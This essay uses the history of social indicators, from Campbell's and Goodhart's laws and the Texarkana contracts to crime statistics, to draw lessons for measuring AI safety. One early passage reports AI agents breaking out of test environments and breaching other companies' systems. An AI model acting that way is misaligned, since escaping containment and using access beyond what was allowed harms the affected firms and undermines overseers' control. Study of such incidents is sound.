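# Lessons from social indicators and the Sustainable Development Goals for measuring AI safety

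## What an indicator is and how a proxy replaces an outcome

A government that wants to know whether artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming safer has to decide what to count. Governments have faced similar decisions with social indicators, which are statistics about conditions such as health, crime and poverty. Since the 1830s, reformers and officials in Europe and the United States have used these statistics to judge how people live and whether policies help them. Many of the statistics became less accurate measures of the conditions they were meant to track, often after people began to rely on them.

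The British government uses "AI safety" to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Measuring safety in this sense means counting harms, such as a delivery robot injuring a pedestrian, a fraudster using a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's account, or a lender's software turning people down because of their race. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights. Loss of control over AI systems should also be counted. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes AI agents that broke out of their test environments and got into other companies' systems, including OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

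Most of what a government can easily count falls into three groups: inputs, such as the money and staff that companies devote to safety; activities, such as audits and published risk policies; and test scores, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. All of these may help to prevent harm, but a country could do well on all of them and still have a great deal of fraud. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) separates harms, which have already happened, from risks, which concern whether and how harms might occur. It finds that most risk frameworks still focus on checklists and the provider's own controls. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) points out that a system can meet baseline safety requirements and still do damage over months of use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving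 a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm.

### The terms, with health as the example

An outcome is the condition people care about, such as being healthy or safe from fraud. Nobody can observe a nation's health directly, so health ministries look at life expectancy, infant deaths, hospital admissions and how people say they feel in surveys. Each of these is an indicator, a statistic that people use to judge something they cannot measure directly. Cobb and Rixford (1998), in *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, give much the same definition and add that many writers use the word loosely for any data on social conditions.

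A proxy is a measurable quantity that takes the place of an outcome. Infant mortality becomes a proxy for health when an official stops asking how healthy the country is and asks only how many infants died.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Hospital admissions have poor construct validity as a measure of illness, because they rise when a town opens a hospital and fall when the hospital closes, regardless of how many people are ill. Life expectancy is a better measure, though it misses arthritis, depression and most other conditions that make people suffer without killing them.

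A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is used to predict. Smoking rates change decades before lung cancer deaths do, so a health ministry that waited for the deaths would learn of its failure a generation late. Smoking rates can serve as an early warning only because epidemiologists have shown that smoking causes cancer.

All of these measures contain errors. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, took from psychology a distinction between variable error, which is noise, and constant error, which is bias. A ministry can tolerate a constant bias. If clinics miss a third of all cases every year, the trend in reported cases is still right. The trend becomes misleading when the bias changes, and rewarding or punishing people based on the reported number is likely to change it.

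### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, proposed two "pessimistic laws", which later writers have combined into one, Campbell's law. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. The law therefore predicts that using an indicator this way makes it less accurate and makes the institution it measures worse at its job.

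Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some of it concerned police forces under pressure to report solved crimes, and some compared the vote count with the census in Chicago. People there distrusted the vote count, despite its elaborate precautions, and trusted the census, which had very few. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently almost nobody had used the census for political decisions.

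In the same paper, Campbell names the US cost-of-living index among the indicators that seem fairly immune to distortion, although it was already used regularly in political decisions. This example doesn't fit his law well. A likely explanation is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics produces the index and gains nothing when it moves. Heavy use may corrupt an indicator only if the people who stand to gain can also influence it.

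Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, came to a similar idea from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, so they looked for a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income and that they could steer instead. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted online, Goodhart grants that the oil shock and other disturbances explain part of this, but finds it remarkable that the breakdown looked worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity" will "tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it to control something. The conference paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), deals with Britain's unhappy experience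 of a monetary regime adopted in 1971. Goodhart meant the law as a throwaway joke. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law describe different problems, though many writers treat them as one, and the difference affects what an auditor can do. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's arguably came first, and that people have stretched Goodhart's perhaps to the point of ambiguity. Suppose that people who walk a lot are healthier than people who do not, and that an employer begins to pay staff for each step on a pedometer. An employee who ties the pedometer to a dog has corrupted the record, which is Campbell's concern. Another employee walks every step but gets little healthier, because the original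 correlation arose partly from healthy people choosing to walk. The step count is then no longer a good indicator of health even though this employee hasn't cheated, which is Goodhart's concern. An auditor can catch the first employee, but the second employee's figures would pass any audit, and the employer would discover the problem only by measuring health in some other way.

Goodhart's later account is closer to Campbell's. Goodhart writes that authorities that have set a target like to show that they met it, and may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the result.

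### The Texarkana contracts

Campbell's clearest case comes from schools. Around 1970, American school districts were trying out performance contracts, in which a district hires a company to teach selected pupils and pays it according to their measured achievement (Hall and Stucker, *Performance Contracting in Education*, 1971). Nearly 100 districts used these contracts for reading and mathematics. In Texarkana, contractors brought teaching machines and individual lessons to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each child's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test.

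The contractors argued in their defense that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Most people found this scandalous, but the argument had some merit. The contract did tie success to the score, and educators were still debating whether it was acceptable for teachers to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.

Campbell thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators where teachers aim at general competence. A child who has learned to read will do well on a sample of reading questions, so the score supports a conclusion about what else the child can read. This inference holds only if teachers have not taught the specific questions in the sample.

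Campbell also reports rumours of subtler tricks in remedial education. A programme could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, to make the later gain look larger. It could also admit only the lowest scorers. Some of those children would have had a bad day, and their scores would rise on the second test without any teaching (regression to the mean).

An outside evaluator exposed the Texarkana contractors, and in a later trial the Seattle teachers' union did the monitoring. The federal Office of Economic Opportunity ran a much larger trial in 1970–71, with about 27,000 pupils in 18 districts, at an estimated cost of $6 million. According to GAO's *Evaluation of the Office of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, a separate contractor handled testing and analysis, so the six companies doing the teaching were at least not also in charge of the testing.

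### Ten hours of work

A simple example illustrates the pressure on the Texarkana contractors. Suppose a worker has ten hours. An hour of real work raises both the outcome and the measure by one. An hour spent only on raising the measure, such as by drilling test answers, raises it by two and leaves the outcome unchanged.

If no reward depends on the measure, the worker has no reason to spend time on the number. Ten hours of real work produce an outcome of 10 and a measure of 10, so the measure is accurate. If the employer starts paying one dollar for each point on the measure, an hour of real work earns one dollar and an hour on the number earns two. A worker who cares only about pay then puts all ten hours into the number. The measure doubles to 20 and the outcome falls to zero.

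A less ruthless worker might spend only part of the day, *g* hours, on the number. The measure is then 10 + *g* and the outcome is 10 − *g*, so the outcome falls by one point for each point the measure rises. An employer who promotes the highest scorer among such workers will promote the one with the lowest outcome.

Next, an auditor catches a share *p* of the number-only work and strikes it from the record. An hour of that work now earns 2(1 − *p*) dollars on average. Real work earns one dollar an hour, so it pays better only if *p* is above one half. An audit that catches 30 per cent leaves the outcome at zero and only makes the false figure smaller. If the worker is also fined two dollars for each hour caught, the average falls to 2 − 4*p*, and real work pays better once *p* is above one quarter.

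| Arrangement | Pay for an hour of real work | Average pay for an hour on the number | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for the measure | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward, no audit | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Reward, audit catches 30% | 1 | 1.40 | 14 | 0 |
| Reward, audit catches 60% | 1 | 0.80 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward, audit catches 30%, with the fine | 1 | 0.80 | 10 | 10 |

Real workers differ in scruples and in skill at gaming, so a better audit would shift behaviour in the same direction as in the table, but gradually rather than in a sudden jump.

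The example is a stripped-down version of a model from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer and a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Pay then has a job that simpler models had left out: besides making people work harder, it directs their attention. Their leading illustration is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who may therefore neglect curiosity, writing and speech. Where the employer can measure one task and cannot measure the other at all, the best reward per unit of measured performance is

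α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, as happens when both draw on the same hours, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as effort on it increases. The denominator shrinks the reward when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). The numerator matters more for indicators. As the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, or the two tasks draw more heavily on the same hours, the right reward for the measured task falls, and it can reach zero or become negative even when the measure contains no error.

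Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not care, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's effort away from care. Unlike punctuality, the number-only hours in the arithmetic above have no value of their own, so they correspond to a case that Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a note, in which the worker manipulates the measure itself. In that case, the best reward balances the waste from manipulation against the real work that the reward encourages.

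The case for flat pay assumes that people do a decent amount of work without a reward, which defenders of targets can reasonably dispute. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that workers enjoy their work up to a point. If the worker in the example gave only six hours unprompted, the outcome without rewards would be 6. A reward with a strong audit would raise it to 10, and a reward with a weak audit would reduce it to 0. The effect of a reward therefore depends heavily on the quality of the audit, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely as well.

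### Wrong from the start, corrupted, or unused

An indicator can fail even when nobody games it, because the measure was wrong from the start. A district without a clinic records very little disease, even if many people there are sick. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, so a count of mandatory reports would have left it out. Checking every entry in that count would not reveal the omission. Only changing the definition or the way the data are collected would help.

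Other measures are sound until they become targets. Campbell describes what happened when Soviet planners turned serviceable summaries of a factory's output, including its weight and the number of items, into production goals. A nail factory judged by weight made the largest nails, and one judged by the number of items made the smallest. Neither target produced the sizes people wanted. Many commentators, including Campbell, have assumed that several imperfect indicators together would be harder to corrupt than one, but V. F. Ridgway, who had written about the side effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted it.

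An indicator can also be sound and honestly collected but have no effect because nobody acts on it. In the 1910s, partly on the advice of the Russell Sage Foundation, American towns carried out more than two thousand surveys of schools, health, crime and other local conditions. The organisers expected an informed public to demand reforms, but the results seldom matched their hopes. Cobb and Rixford blame a habit of describing conditions without asking what caused them, which left readers with a list of problems and no idea what to do about them. That is probably part of the reason, though officials can also ignore data that come with a good explanation.

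Tying money to a neglected indicator would get people to read it but also give them a reason to tamper with it. The Chicago census had kept its good reputation while it had very little influence. For decades, officials had neglected even the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each count.

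## The American social indicators movement, from 1966 to the early 1980s

The largest American effort to make the government use social statistics grew out of the space programme. In the early 1960s, NASA sponsored a project at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to study how the effort to reach the moon was affecting American society. Governments now ask a similar question about AI. The researchers found that nobody had collected the data they needed, and several began arguing for better data. Raymond Bauer, a Harvard professor, edited the resulting book, *Social Indicators* (1966), and historians usually date the movement from it. Bauer defined social indicators broadly, as statistics and "all other forms of evidence" that help people judge where they stand relative to their goals and whether particular programmes work.

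### What the founders wanted

The movement's founders complained that federal agencies mostly counted their own activities. *Social Indicators* (Knezo, 1973), a review written for Congress, quotes Wilbur Cohen, a senior official at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), as saying the government knew "how many doctors there are, but not how much illness they cure". Hunger statistics had the same fault. Officials cited the growth of food stamps and school lunches as a sign that hunger was falling. R. Mendelsohn, a paediatrician at the University of Illinois, wanted them to look at children's height, serious infections and infant deaths, and to compare families in the programmes with families outside them. The comparison would have needed care, because families in the programmes were probably poorer to begin with.

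For Bauer's book, the sociologist Albert Biderman tested how well official statistics covered national goals. He took 81 goals that a presidential commission had set in 1960 and looked for a matching statistical series in the two main federal compendiums. He found one for only 59 per cent of the goals. All ten goals for health, all nine for economic growth and all five for education had a series, but only three of the thirteen for the arts, science and technology did. Even this count was generous, because a goal could pass Biderman's test with a series that had poor construct validity. Cohen thought, for example, that practically none of the education data measured what students had learned.

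The founders also envied economists. Since 1946 a Council of Economic Advisers in the president's office had helped with a yearly economic report, and a joint committee of Congress had held hearings on it. In 1964 Congress followed the economists' advice to cut taxes, and the economy seemed to respond as they had predicted. Cobb and Rixford describe how this success encouraged other social scientists to think that a similar council would do the same for social policy. Bertram Gross, who had helped to draft the law that created the economic council, used a chapter of Bauer's book to propose a full system of social accounts. He had no common unit for adding a year of schooling to a burglary, whereas the national income accounts can add haircuts to steel because both have a price in dollars.

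### *Toward a Social Report*

In March 1966 President Lyndon Johnson told the secretary of health, education, and welfare (HEW) to develop social statistics to supplement the economic ones. The department appointed the economist Mancur Olson to the new post of deputy assistant secretary for social indicators. It also recruited a panel of leading social scientists, co-chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell and William Gorham of HEW, according to Resources' *Beyond GNP*. The department released the result, *Toward a Social Report*, in January 1969, on the last day of Johnson's presidency. Time's *Social Policy* called it a farewell gift to his successor, Richard Nixon. The report's chapters covered health, social mobility, the physical environment, poverty, public order, learning and the arts, and participation and alienation.

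Olson defined a social indicator as a "statistic of direct normative interest" that helps people judge, briefly and fairly, how the main parts of a society are doing. The encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators* explains that this implies a test of whether people are better off when the figure moves in the right direction and nothing else changes. Health and crime rates pass this test, but the number of doctors or police officers fails because a country could hire more of both without becoming healthier or safer. A company's spending on AI safety would fail for the same reason.

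Olson's condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet. Street robberies fall when the police catch more robbers, but they also fall when people become too frightened to go out after dark, so the robbery rate alone cannot show whether life has improved. His definition also assumes that a society agrees on what needs improving and what would count as an improvement. Almost everyone would agree that fewer infant deaths are better, but people would disagree much more about a falling marriage rate.

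The document had a cool reception. In a review article titled *Toward A Social Report*, Taeuber (1970) remarked that it was short, at 101 pages, and that much of it concerned problems of measurement. He concluded that it was "best seen as a brief for its own brand of social indicators". That was fair, though Olson's panel had promised only a step towards a social report. The Nixon administration did not produce a second report.

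### The proposed Council of Social Advisers

Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota tried to make the social report a legal requirement. Under his bill, the president would appoint a three-member Council of Social Advisers, with the Senate's confirmation. The council would monitor conditions such as education, health and housing, and the president would have to report on them every year.

Mondale argued in *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency* that officials were running social programmes on hunches and good intentions. Joseph Califano, formerly Johnson's chief domestic adviser, told a Senate hearing that in 1965 HEW did not know who was receiving welfare. Many Americans believed that the rolls were full of men who could work. The department took almost two years to produce the figures, which showed that about 50,000 of the 7.3 million recipients, less than 1%, were able-bodied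 men.

Mondale's other main example was the Job Corps, a training programme for young people from poor families that officials had measured only in isolation. Federal auditors reported that it cost $6,000 to $8,000 a year for each trainee and that only 65 per cent of trainees could count as successes. These figures helped the Nixon administration justify cutting the programme, and about 17,000 young people lost their places. Nobody had asked whether 65 per cent was a good result for such trainees. When members of Congress requested a comparison with other training programmes, the auditors replied that the data were not available. A programme that the administration had preferred later turned out to succeed with only 30 to 50 per cent of its trainees. That comparison is unreliable unless the two programmes took in similar people, but a council could at least have looked into it before the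 cuts.

Officials under both Johnson and Nixon opposed the bill. Johnson's officials thought existing offices could do the work, and Nixon's budget bureau said a council would duplicate them. In July 1969 Nixon set up a small National Goals Research Staff inside the White House and told it to report every Fourth of July. The White House disbanded the staff after its only report, which the *New York Times* criticised for containing neither goals nor priorities. Mondale concluded that such a body would last only if Congress created it by law.

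Congress never enacted the proposal. The first bill, from 1967, had hearings but did not get out of committee. (Knezo credits it to Senator Fred Harris, but Mondale claims it as his own.) The Senate passed a new version on 10 September 1970, after dropping a joint committee that would have examined the yearly report, and passed the proposal again in July 1972. Both times the companion bills stalled in the House. Mondale reintroduced the bill in January 1973, again without success. Solovey (2024), in *Closing the "Domestic Intelligence Gap"*, calls the proposal the most ambitious attempt of its half-century to give social science a role at the top of American government, and links its failure to the declining power of liberal reformers.

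Even if Congress had created the council, it might have disappointed its supporters, because it would have given the president better-informed advice but done little to check him. Mondale accepted that the council's conclusions would not contradict the president who had appointed its members, and he hoped that other readers would use the data in its reports to draw their own conclusions.

### Whether to wait for better data

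Some of the movement's most respected researchers opposed the council, including Eleanor Bernert Sheldon, who became president of the Social Science Research Council in 1972, and the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan. Both had studied under William Ogburn at the University of Chicago. Ogburn had directed *Recent Social Trends* (1933), a survey of more than 1,500 pages for President Herbert Hoover. He believed that such a work should present facts without interpretation or advice. The survey appeared in the middle of the Great Depression and gave the government little idea of how to respond to it.

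Sheldon nevertheless agreed with Ogburn that researchers should first build long and reliable series, then work out how to classify them, and only later try to explain social change. Duncan wanted them to repeat old surveys with the same questions, because otherwise nobody could tell whether anything had changed. In 1972 the Social Science Research Council, which opposed even a yearly social report, opened a centre in Washington to coordinate this research, with almost $200,000 from the National Science Foundation.

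Sheldon had good reasons for caution. Economists broadly agreed on their goals, understood their problems better than sociologists did, and had a stronger theory to connect the two. With Kenneth Land, Sheldon listed the conditions a social indicator had to meet before it could guide policy. People had to agree that it reflected the problem, researchers had to know what caused the problem, society had to have decided what it wanted, and the measure had to point towards a remedy. Hardly any indicator met all four conditions in 1972. A council that had to advise the president every year would have been tempted to fill the gaps with opinion, and its statistics would have lost credibility.

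Supporters of a council replied that Congress would go on paying for welfare, schools and job training whether or not sociologists had finished their theory, so officials would have to guess if rough indicators were not published. Mondale also pointed out that social scientists had understood conditions in Watts, Detroit and Newark before the riots there, but had published their findings in academic journals that decision-makers did not read. In *The Quality of Life and Social Indicators*, Cohen (1972), a former secretary of HEW, thought it might take another one or two hundred years to perfect a generally accepted concept of the quality of life, but he still wanted annual reports to start at once.

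The negative income tax, which would let people on welfare take a job and keep some of their benefits, supports part of each argument. Its advocates expected recipients to work more and the total cost of welfare to fall, and the government tested this in a large trial. According to Cobb and Rixford, most researchers concluded that it did not reduce the cost, though some dispute how to read the results. The advocates had misjudged the causes, as Sheldon might have warned. But the researchers discovered the mistake by testing a specific policy, which took far less time than building up a general stock of social data. A yearly report would probably have done more good than harm if it had only described conditions and left claims about remedies to trials like this one.

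### Who read *Social Indicators 1973*

The government eventually published a report that satisfied neither camp. The Office of Management and Budget's *Social Indicators, 1973* (1974) was a collection of charts and tables with almost no commentary. Cobb and Rixford report that the interpretation was removed under political pressure inside the Nixon administration, because any interpretation would have been political. According to Time's *American Notes*, the report was a 258-page paperback that cost $7.80 and covered housing, employment, life and death rates, public safety, education and leisure. Knezo had expected it early in 1973, but the official catalogue dates it to 1974.

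In *The Potential of Social Indicators*, Caplan and Barton (1978) checked whether anyone had used the book *Social Indicators 1973*, a check that publishers of official statistics rarely make. Earlier, 94 per cent of 204 federal officials had said that data of this kind would be valuable. In July 1975, 270 upper-level federal executives received a questionnaire about the book, and 115 returned it. Of these, 90 had never heard of the book, 20 knew of it but had not used it, and five had used it in their work. None of them said that its data had played an important part in a policy decision.

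More than a third of the executives who replied described policy-related uses of social indicators that they had obtained elsewhere, and some of these uses had affected important decisions. Caplan and Barton also conducted 28 interviews, in which officials said they could routinely get the same or better data from other sources. They found the book narrow and out of date, and wanted interpretation of the trends and more information about how people felt about their own lives. They did like the graphics and the idea of a single compendium.

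These complaints are useful, but they can directly explain only why the 20 executives who knew about the book didn't use it. The other 90 non-users didn't know about it, so a more analytical edition would also have needed better distribution to reach them.

The response rate was 43 per cent. If none of the 155 executives who did not reply had used the book, the true share of users was about 2 per cent. If all of them had, it was 59 per cent, which is hardly credible. People who had used the book had more reason to reply than people who had never heard of it, so the 4 per cent among those who replied is more likely to be too high than too low.

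The 94 per cent is harder to interpret. Officials could say that better data would be valuable without committing to anything, and the question was about a kind of data, whereas the later questionnaire was about one particular book. Stated interest was a poor guide to use. A government planning a new set of indicators would learn more by asking officials which decisions they expect to make with it and where they get their figures now.

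### Why the movement faded

Two more volumes followed, around 1977 and 1980, and then the series ended. The centre in Washington closed during the 1980s as its funding ran out. *Whatever Happened to Social Indicators?*, a 1989 symposium in the *Journal of Public Policy*, offered many of the explanations for the movement's decline that later writers have repeated.

The social indicators movement was in difficulty long before Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. The National Science Foundation expected to spend almost $5 million on social indicators research in the 1973 fiscal year, but one of its officials, Murray Aborn, had already warned researchers in November 1971 that they might lose their special funding unless they made significant progress soon. The encyclopedia entry names conservative governments and large budget deficits as the most important immediate causes of the movement's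 decline, which fits the date Reagan took office. But British statisticians continued to publish a yearly social report after Britain elected a Conservative government in 1979. Reagan's budget cuts probably ended a programme that few people still defended.

Many writers have blamed the lack of a theory. Economists could estimate how a tax cut would affect employment, but nobody could say with any confidence what would reduce alienation. This was a real weakness. Denis Johnston, who oversaw the second and third volumes, thought that descriptive statistics were inherently bad at explaining social conditions. But governments kept their economic statistics even after economists, using their models, failed to prevent inflation and unemployment from rising together in the 1970s. A theory evidently helps an indicator gain influence, but the indicator can keep that influence after people lose confidence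 in the theory.

The lack of a common unit explains why the movement never produced a single social counterpart to national income, which was one of its hopes, but not why officials ignored the individual indicators. Officials can act on infant deaths without first converting them into dollars.

The lack of interpretation mattered more, as it had for the town surveys of the 1910s, but interpretation might not have been enough either. Peter Henriot, whom Knezo cites among the sceptics, argued that Chicago had concentrated its public housing mainly because of political pressure against spreading it around the city. More information about the social harms would hardly have changed the decision.

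The most convincing explanation is that the volumes had no particular user. Most of the figures came from agencies that already had them, and no official had to respond when a trend worsened. The economic reports went to people who could act on them. A committee of Congress held hearings on the yearly report, Congress could change taxes and spending, and the Federal Reserve could change interest rates. If Mondale's bill had become law, the social report would at least have had an author whom senators could summon and question.

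### What survived

Much of the data collection survived, mostly where an agency or a research community needed a specific series. The movement helped create the American Housing Survey, the General Social Survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour, and the national survey of crime victims. Federal departments also kept publishing regular reports on single subjects, such as *Health, United States* and *The Condition of Education*. These reports are narrower in scope than Olson's, but each has readers with a specific use for it.

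General social reports lasted longer in Europe. Britain started *Social Trends* in 1970, and France, the Netherlands and West Germany developed national reports too. Researchers comparing these countries with the United States point to their more ambitious welfare policies, governments that were more willing to intervene, and innovative statistical agencies. The United States also had no central statistical office, so no agency was the obvious one to produce a general report. These explanations suggest that the European reports lasted because they had institutional support, but they do not show that the reports had more influence on decisions. Nobody seems to have studied their readership as Caplan and Barton studied that of the American report.

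Sweden avoided one of Sheldon's objections. In 1965 a Swedish minister set up a committee to ask what information people would need for a proper public debate about low incomes, and this led to the Level of Living Survey of 1968. Its director, Sten Johansson, looked for bad conditions instead of trying to define the good life. Interviewers asked workers whether their jobs required lifting 60 kilograms, left them greasy with oil, or exposed them to ear-shattering noise, rather than whether they were satisfied with their work. Johansson also refused to combine the answers into one score, because he thought politicians should decide how much each problem mattered. A survey of harms needs less consensus than a survey of welfare, since people who disagree about what makes a good life can often agree that nobody should have to work in deafening noise.

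### How the unemployment rate became influential

The unemployment rate is now one of the most influential social statistics in the world, but the first serious American attempt to measure it in the Depression failed. The designers of the 1930 census had no agreed definition of unemployment, so they sorted people into seven groups by work situation and hoped to decide later which groups to count. Cobb and Rixford note that the designers had not settled, for example, how to classify people who were on strike, worked now and then in a family business, were looking for a first job, or had retired early after failing to find another one. Some of the groups turned out to contain both employed and unemployed people, and later analysis could not separate them. The country therefore had no baseline for judging whether its efforts against unemployment were working.

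This case suggests that Sheldon's advice to collect data first and develop categories afterwards is risky. The census takers did that, and their data were useless for the purpose that mattered most. Sheldon could fairly answer that researchers can correct their questions when they repeat a survey, whereas a census gives them only one chance every ten years.

By the end of the 1930s, government statisticians had settled on asking people what they had done in a particular week. Those who had worked were counted as employed, and those who had not worked but had looked for a job were counted as unemployed. In 1940 the federal government began asking a sample of households such questions every month. A well-known flaw of this definition is that people who give up looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate may fall in a long recession because people have lost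 hope of finding a job.

The unemployment rate needed more than a workable definition to become influential. In the Employment Act of 1946, Congress made promoting employment a federal responsibility and created the Council of Economic Advisers to advise the president on how to do it. The council publishes the rate in a monthly bulletin for members of Congress, business leaders and the Federal Reserve, who can all do something about employment. By contrast, scientists developed good measures of noise in the 1970s and linked noise to stress, and mayors received constant complaints about it, but the measurements led to very little action.

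### Who controls the statisticians

An influential statistic gives politicians a reason to care who produces it. For example, Massachusetts created a Bureau of Statistics of Labor in 1869, and its first directors, Henry Oliver and George McNeill, sympathised with the labour movement. They wanted to show that workers lived badly and that employers paid them less than their labour was worth. Manufacturers, landlords and financiers complained that the directors were forcing the facts to fit their theories. After the Labor Reform party collapsed in 1872, the governor replaced both men.

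Carroll Wright, who took over in 1873, promised to gather facts and avoid theories. He did this well enough to become the first US commissioner of labor in 1885 and hold the post for twenty years. Cobb and Rixford consider this neutrality partly a pretence, because Wright argued in public that the facts would prevent labour agitation. The governor's decision was clearly political, but the complaint about the first directors had some substance. They had set out to prove a theory and lacked the methods to test it, and a statistical office that does this gives its opponents an excuse to take it over.

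President Donald Trump did not have the same excuse in August 2025, when he dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A few hours earlier, the bureau had reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July, and had lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the figures had been rigged, but gave no evidence. The bureau routinely revises its estimates because it publishes the first ones before all the employers in its survey have replied. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in 2019, said the commissioner does not see the monthly numbers until the staff have finished preparing them.

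The bureau used to have no stake in whether its figures rose or fell, but a commissioner who can be fired over a weak jobs report has an incentive to produce a strong one. Even if every later commissioner resists that pressure and the staff work exactly as before, people now have a reason to question a good jobs figure.

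## Crime counted by the police and crime reported by victims

Mayors and voters judge police forces by figures that the police themselves produce, which puts the police in a more awkward position than the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Since 1930, American forces have sent crime counts to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which combines them into national totals. The government has also asked a sample of households directly about crime since 1972. This survey, which outlived the social indicators movement, lets researchers compare the police figures with a source that the police do not control.

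### From a stolen bicycle to a statistic

A bicycle theft enters the national total only if the owner notices it and tells the police, and an officer records it under the right heading. A change at any of these steps can raise or lower the total even if the number of stolen bicycles stays the same.

Owners usually notice a stolen bicycle, but many fraud victims never discover the fraud, and many people wrongly rejected by a lender's software never discover the mistake. Victims who do notice often don't tell the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates from victims' answers that the police learned of about 48 per cent of violent crimes and 30 per cent of property crimes that year. Some victims fear reprisals or do not want to get the offender into trouble. Others think that the police could not help or that the crime was too trivial to report.

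Victims reported 75 per cent of vehicle thefts but only 25 per cent of other household thefts. Cars are worth more than most stolen goods, but insurance is probably also a reason, because insurers generally want a police report before they pay. Recorded theft can therefore rise when more households insure their belongings. If 1,000 bicycles are stolen every year and wider home insurance raises the number reported from 400 to 600, reported thefts rise by half while actual thefts stay the same.

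The amount of recorded crime also depends on the police. Recorded violent crime rose from 1973 to 1992, and *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) cites an analysis that attributed part of the rise to greater police productivity. A force that loses staff may record less crime because its productivity falls.

Officers also have to classify what they record. The FBI's total for violent crime includes aggravated assault but leaves out simple assault, so an officer who records an attack as simple assault keeps it out of the total. The older of the FBI's two reporting systems counts only the most serious offence in each incident. If a burglar badly injures a householder, that system counts the assault but not the burglary.

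A new definition can change the recorded crime rate more than any single officer can. In 2013 the FBI renamed the offence of "forcible rape" to "rape" and redefined it based on lack of consent. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 26.9 rapes per 100,000 people for 2012 and 36.5 for 2013. The rate had stayed between 26.8 and 27.9 for five years, so the new definition probably accounts for nearly all of the increase.

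### Pressure on the clearance rate

The clearance rate is the share of recorded crimes that the police count as solved. In 2025 American forces cleared 47.4 per cent of violent crimes and 17.4 per cent of property crimes. A force can raise its rate by catching more offenders, but there are easier ways. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 burglaries and solved 200, a rate of 20 per cent. If officers leave 200 of the unsolved burglaries out of the record, the rate rises to 25 per cent, and burglary also seems to have fallen by a fifth. If they record everything but persuade a burglar in custody to confess to 50 of the unsolved burglaries, the rate also rises to 25 per cent.

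Campbell found examples of both methods in a 1966 study of the police by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Some officers failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime. Outsiders could hardly check, because nobody kept an independent record of complaints.

The confessions came from plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor and a defendant agree on a charge and a punishment to avoid a trial. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. The false confessions damaged police work as well as the statistics, as Campbell's law predicts. Burglars who claimed the most crimes received the most leniency, and the police had little reason to keep looking for the real culprits.

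Campbell's largest example is President Nixon's crackdown on crime. Police forces recorded fewer of the crimes they learned of and moved others into less serious categories, and Campbell concluded that the crackdown's main effect was to corrupt the crime figures. He thought this case was well documented and cited three studies from 1972. His caution about anecdotal evidence applies to the burglars' confessions, since Skolnick could not say how many were false. Researchers can detect downgrading by examining police records, but they have more difficulty showing that the crackdown did little to crime itself, because the regular national survey of victims only began in 1972.

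### How the victim survey works

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, an office of the Department of Justice, runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, but the interviewers are Census Bureau staff, who gain nothing from a high or low crime count. In a typical year they interview about 240,000 people in a nationally representative sample of 150,000 households. They ask everyone aged 12 or over about crimes they experienced in the previous six months and whether the police found out.

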